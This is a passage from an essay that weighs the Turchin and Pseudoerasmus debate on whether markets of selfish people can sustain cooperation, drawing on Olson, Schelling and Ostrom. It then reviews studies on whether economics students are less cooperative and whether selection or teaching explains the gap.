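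The argument goes too far as a matter of logic. A commenter who writes as Pseudoerasmus gave the best reply, using an idea from the economist Mancur Olson. Suppose the valley has a ruler who takes a tenth of every harvest. If the bank saves crops worth 3,000, his share is 300, so he has a selfish reason to spend some of it on catching dishonest inspectors. Suppose also that an inspector's post is worth 3 a month more to him than any other job, and that he would lose it if he took the bribe of 5. He does better to refuse as long as he expects to stay for at least two more months. None of this requires anyone to be fair, but the ruler must expect to stay in power, because a ruler who might fall next week would do better to seize the whole harvest.

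That is enough to show that selfish people could sustain public goods, though not that real societies work this way. Pseudoerasmus doubts that Germany, Denmark or Japan functions only because selfish people fear punishment. He also wonders whether bankers obey insider trading rules out of goodness or because they fear getting caught, and says the evidence doesn't settle how much each motive contributes. Turchin told him to choose between the two positions, but Pseudoerasmus was right to refuse, because a society of selfish people could work even if ours isn't one.

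Turchin makes a better point when he replies that businesspeople who grow rich under the rules can use their money to change them. Milanovic's scheme needs laws that turn private interest to the public good, but people who care only about profit will buy different laws if they can. Turchin's example is Russia in the 1990s, where he says officials, gangsters and new entrepreneurs all pursued their private interests until the state failed. He accepts that the causes were complex. We can't tell from a single collapse how much was due to people's values and how much to weak courts and police, but it does show that markets can't be relied on to supply their own rules.

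Turchin also argues that firms are largely cooperative on the inside, and that this is why they exist, since people could otherwise buy and sell each service separately. Economists have made a similar argument since Coase, although Coase emphasised the cost of those transactions and Turchin emphasises that people work together. Turchin calls the cut-throat competition that Jeff Skilling introduced among employees at the energy company Enron deeply destructive, and notes that Milanovic agrees.

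### Cows, fishing grounds and burnt bridges

Pseudoerasmus was most annoyed by the suggestion that economists hadn't noticed the problem of the bribed inspector. He replied that economists who study institutions have known about it for decades, and that the economic historian Douglass North had repeatedly argued that markets need norms to restrain self-interest. Turchin answered that the views of a few exceptional economists don't show what the profession as a whole believes.

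The Nobel prize in economics gives some idea of what the profession values. North shared it in 1993, and Robert Aumann and Thomas Schelling shared it in 2005 for work on "conflict and cooperation". Aumann, an Israeli-American mathematician, showed how people who deal with each other indefinitely can sustain cooperation that would collapse if they met only once. The earlier calculations about buyers and sellers who trade every month are simple examples of the theory he helped build.

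Schelling was more interested in people whose interests partly conflict. The example of the two friends who each head for Grand Central station comes from his work. His book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) also explains why people can gain by limiting their own options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to believe it will stand and fight. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, complains that economic models tend to leave out commitments like this one, and that social trust is hard to represent in them. That is a fair description of many textbook models, but commitment is one of the main subjects of Schelling's book.

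Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on how people manage shared resources. Many scholars had assumed that herders who share a pasture will overgraze it unless the state takes control or somebody owns it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described communities that had found other solutions. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 says that nobody may send more cows to the shared alpine pasture than they can feed through the winter. Fishers at Alanya in Turkey fought over the best spots until they began to draw lots for them each September. Each boat moves to the next spot every day, so everyone gets a turn at the good ones. A crew that tries to fish out of turn will find another crew already there, which has good reason to object.

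The fishers have largely solved the problem of the inspector, because whoever has the right to a spot that day guards it out of self-interest. This counts against Turchin's claim that selfish people can never provide a public good. But Ostrom also found that some communities failed, and she was closer to Turchin in that she thought trust was central to whether people solved such problems. *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) quotes her fear that "we are producing generations of cynical citizens with little trust in one another".

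So economists do study cooperation and motives other than self-interest. But Girardi (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*, writes that although researchers now take a much richer view of human motives, almost all the models in undergraduate textbooks still assume self-interest, mostly through inertia. Turchin's complaint is reasonable when applied to those textbooks, which are also where Rubin did his counting. The two would revise them differently, since Rubin would add more about how selfish traders benefit each other, while Turchin would explain why some traders should not be selfish.

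### Are economics students less cooperative?

Turchin accuses economists of neglecting cooperation. For evidence about what they teach, he points to their students' behavior. He calls it well established that teaching economics makes students less cooperative.

The research began with *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?*, a 1981 article by Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames. They gave people money to divide between a private account, which returned what they put in, and a public account, whose total grew and was then shared equally among the group. First-year graduate students in economics put an average of 20 percent of their money into the public account, while other participants put in an average of 49 percent. When asked what a fair contribution would be, more than a third of the economics students wouldn't answer or gave answers too complicated to classify.

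However, the others were high-school students and undergraduates, half of them female, while the economists were older and probably mostly men. *The games economists play* (Gerlach, 2017) also mentions a failed attempt to replicate the result.

Frank, Gilovich and Regan ran a better experiment in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993). Students met in groups of three, talked for a while, then went to separate rooms and chose whether to cooperate with each of the other two. If both players cooperated, they got $2 each, and if both defected, they got $1 each. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. The payments also included a random amount, so nobody could work out what a partner had done. Economics majors defected 60.4 percent of the time, and other students 38.8 percent. Part of the gap arose because men defected more than women and more of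 the economics majors were men, but a difference of about 17 percentage points remained after the researchers controlled for sex, age and the version of the game.

Economics majors behaved quite differently in a version of the game that let students promise each other to cooperate, although nobody could enforce the promises. They defected 28.6 percent of the time, and other students 25.9 percent. So most of the economics majors could cooperate once they had given their word. That matters more for trade, where people usually make promises, than for problems like litter and pollution, where they usually don't.

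Frank and colleagues also sent questionnaires to 1,245 professors in 23 disciplines, and 576 sent back usable answers. Among the economists, 9.3 percent said they gave nothing to charity, compared with between 1.1 and 4.2 percent in the other groups of disciplines. But economists reported volunteering about as much as everyone else. Economists' total gifts were slightly low, at 91 percent of what Frank and colleagues would have expected given their incomes.

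Selfish people may be more likely to choose economics, so none of this shows that economics courses make students less cooperative. Frank and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the courses contribute. In the games without promises, defection among students of other subjects fell from 53.7 percent in the first two years of university to 40.2 percent in the last two, while among economics majors it fell only from 73.7 to 70.0 percent. They also asked students at the start and end of a term whether they would return a lost envelope containing $100, or report a bill that was too low. Students' answers became less honest most often in an economics course that stressed self-interest, less often in another economics course, and least often in an astronomy course.

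Taylor points out in Conversable Economist's *Maybe Studying Economics Does Not Make You Selfish* (2024) that a survey like this can mislead if economics makes people more willing to admit to selfishness. Yezer and colleagues therefore tested how students behaved. They left 64 unsealed, stamped envelopes in classrooms at George Washington University, each containing ten $1 bills and a note about repaying a loan. Students returned 56 percent of the envelopes left before economics classes (18 of 32), but only 31 percent of those left before other classes (10 of 32).

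There were so few envelopes that the difference could fairly easily be due to chance, and Yezer and colleagues couldn't be sure who had picked them up. They also repeated Frank's honesty survey in four courses and found no clear change over the term. The envelope experiment is weak evidence that economics students are unusually honest, but it is a reason to doubt that the behaviour in the games carries over to ordinary life.

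### Selection or teaching

The University of Zurich used to ask its students every semester whether they would give a few francs to funds for needy and foreign students. Frey and Meier examined 96,783 of these decisions by 28,586 students. Economics and business students gave to at least one fund 61.8 percent of the time, and other students 68.7 percent. But economics and business freshmen already gave less often than other freshmen, at 68.0 compared with 72.8 percent, and freshmen made their first decision before attending any lectures.

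The gap also depended heavily on which subject students chose after their first two years. Those who specialised in economics gave 66.0 percent of the time, compared with 54.2 percent for those who specialised in business. If economic theory made people stingy, we would expect the economics students to give less, since they presumably studied more of it.

Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of a single course. They studied 207 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Some were taking intermediate microeconomics, the course most heavily based on self-interest, and the others were taking nutrition. All played games for real money at the start and end of the semester. The economics students were slightly less generous at the start, but they changed about as much as the nutrition students. The researchers found that none of the four economics courses had a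 discernible effect on students' self-interest or on how selfish they expected others to be.

A larger study, *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?* (Sundemo and Löfgren, 2025), reached a different conclusion. It followed more than 900 students through a degree in business and economics and found that they became less prosocial over time than comparable students. Younger students changed more, and the effect varied between majors such as accounting, finance and economics. An earlier version, *Isolating Nature from Nurture* (Sundemo and Löfgren, 2022), reports no such decline among students of other disciplines.

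The two studies may both be right. One semester is a short time to change someone's character, and a whole degree also involves new friends, internships and thoughts of a career in finance. The students in Sundemo and Löfgren's study were studying business as well as economics, and in Zurich the business students gave least. Etzioni (2015) reviewed dozens of studies and concluded that selection and teaching both play a part. The evidence for selection is stronger, and Turchin was wrong to treat an effect of teaching as settled, but it would be just as premature to rule out an effect from several years of such courses.

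Some of the difference may come from what economics students expect of other people. Gerlach gave 165 students at a British university £12 to share with a stranger. The students knew that a third person could pay £2 to change the division. Economics students offered £2.83 on average, and students of arts and science about £4.80. Both groups had similar ideas of what would be fair and mentioned fairness about equally often, but the economics students expected lower offers from others. Expectations can't be the whole explanation, though. When Frank and colleagues asked students what they would do if they knew that a partner would cooperate, 58 percent of an economics class said they would defect, compared with 34 percent of other students.

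The setting matters too. Snir and colleagues asked students to imagine running a firm with falling profits and to decide how many workers to dismiss. Students who first solved a word-search puzzle containing words like "inflation" and "monopoly" dismissed more workers than those whose puzzle had neutral words, whatever their subject. In another experiment, a puzzle with words like "help" and "solidarity" had the opposite effect. These cues made at least as much difference as being an economics student. But no money or jobs were at stake, and many earlier experiments with such cues have failed to replicate, so it would be unwise to rely on these results alone.

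Students may be too cynical about strangers before they are taught any economics. At the start of term, students in every course that Yezer and colleagues surveyed, including biology and psychology, guessed that a stranger would return a lost $100 about a quarter of the time. In the envelope experiment, strangers returned 28 of 64 envelopes, or 44 percent. Each envelope held only $10, though, and some people who would return $10 might keep $100.
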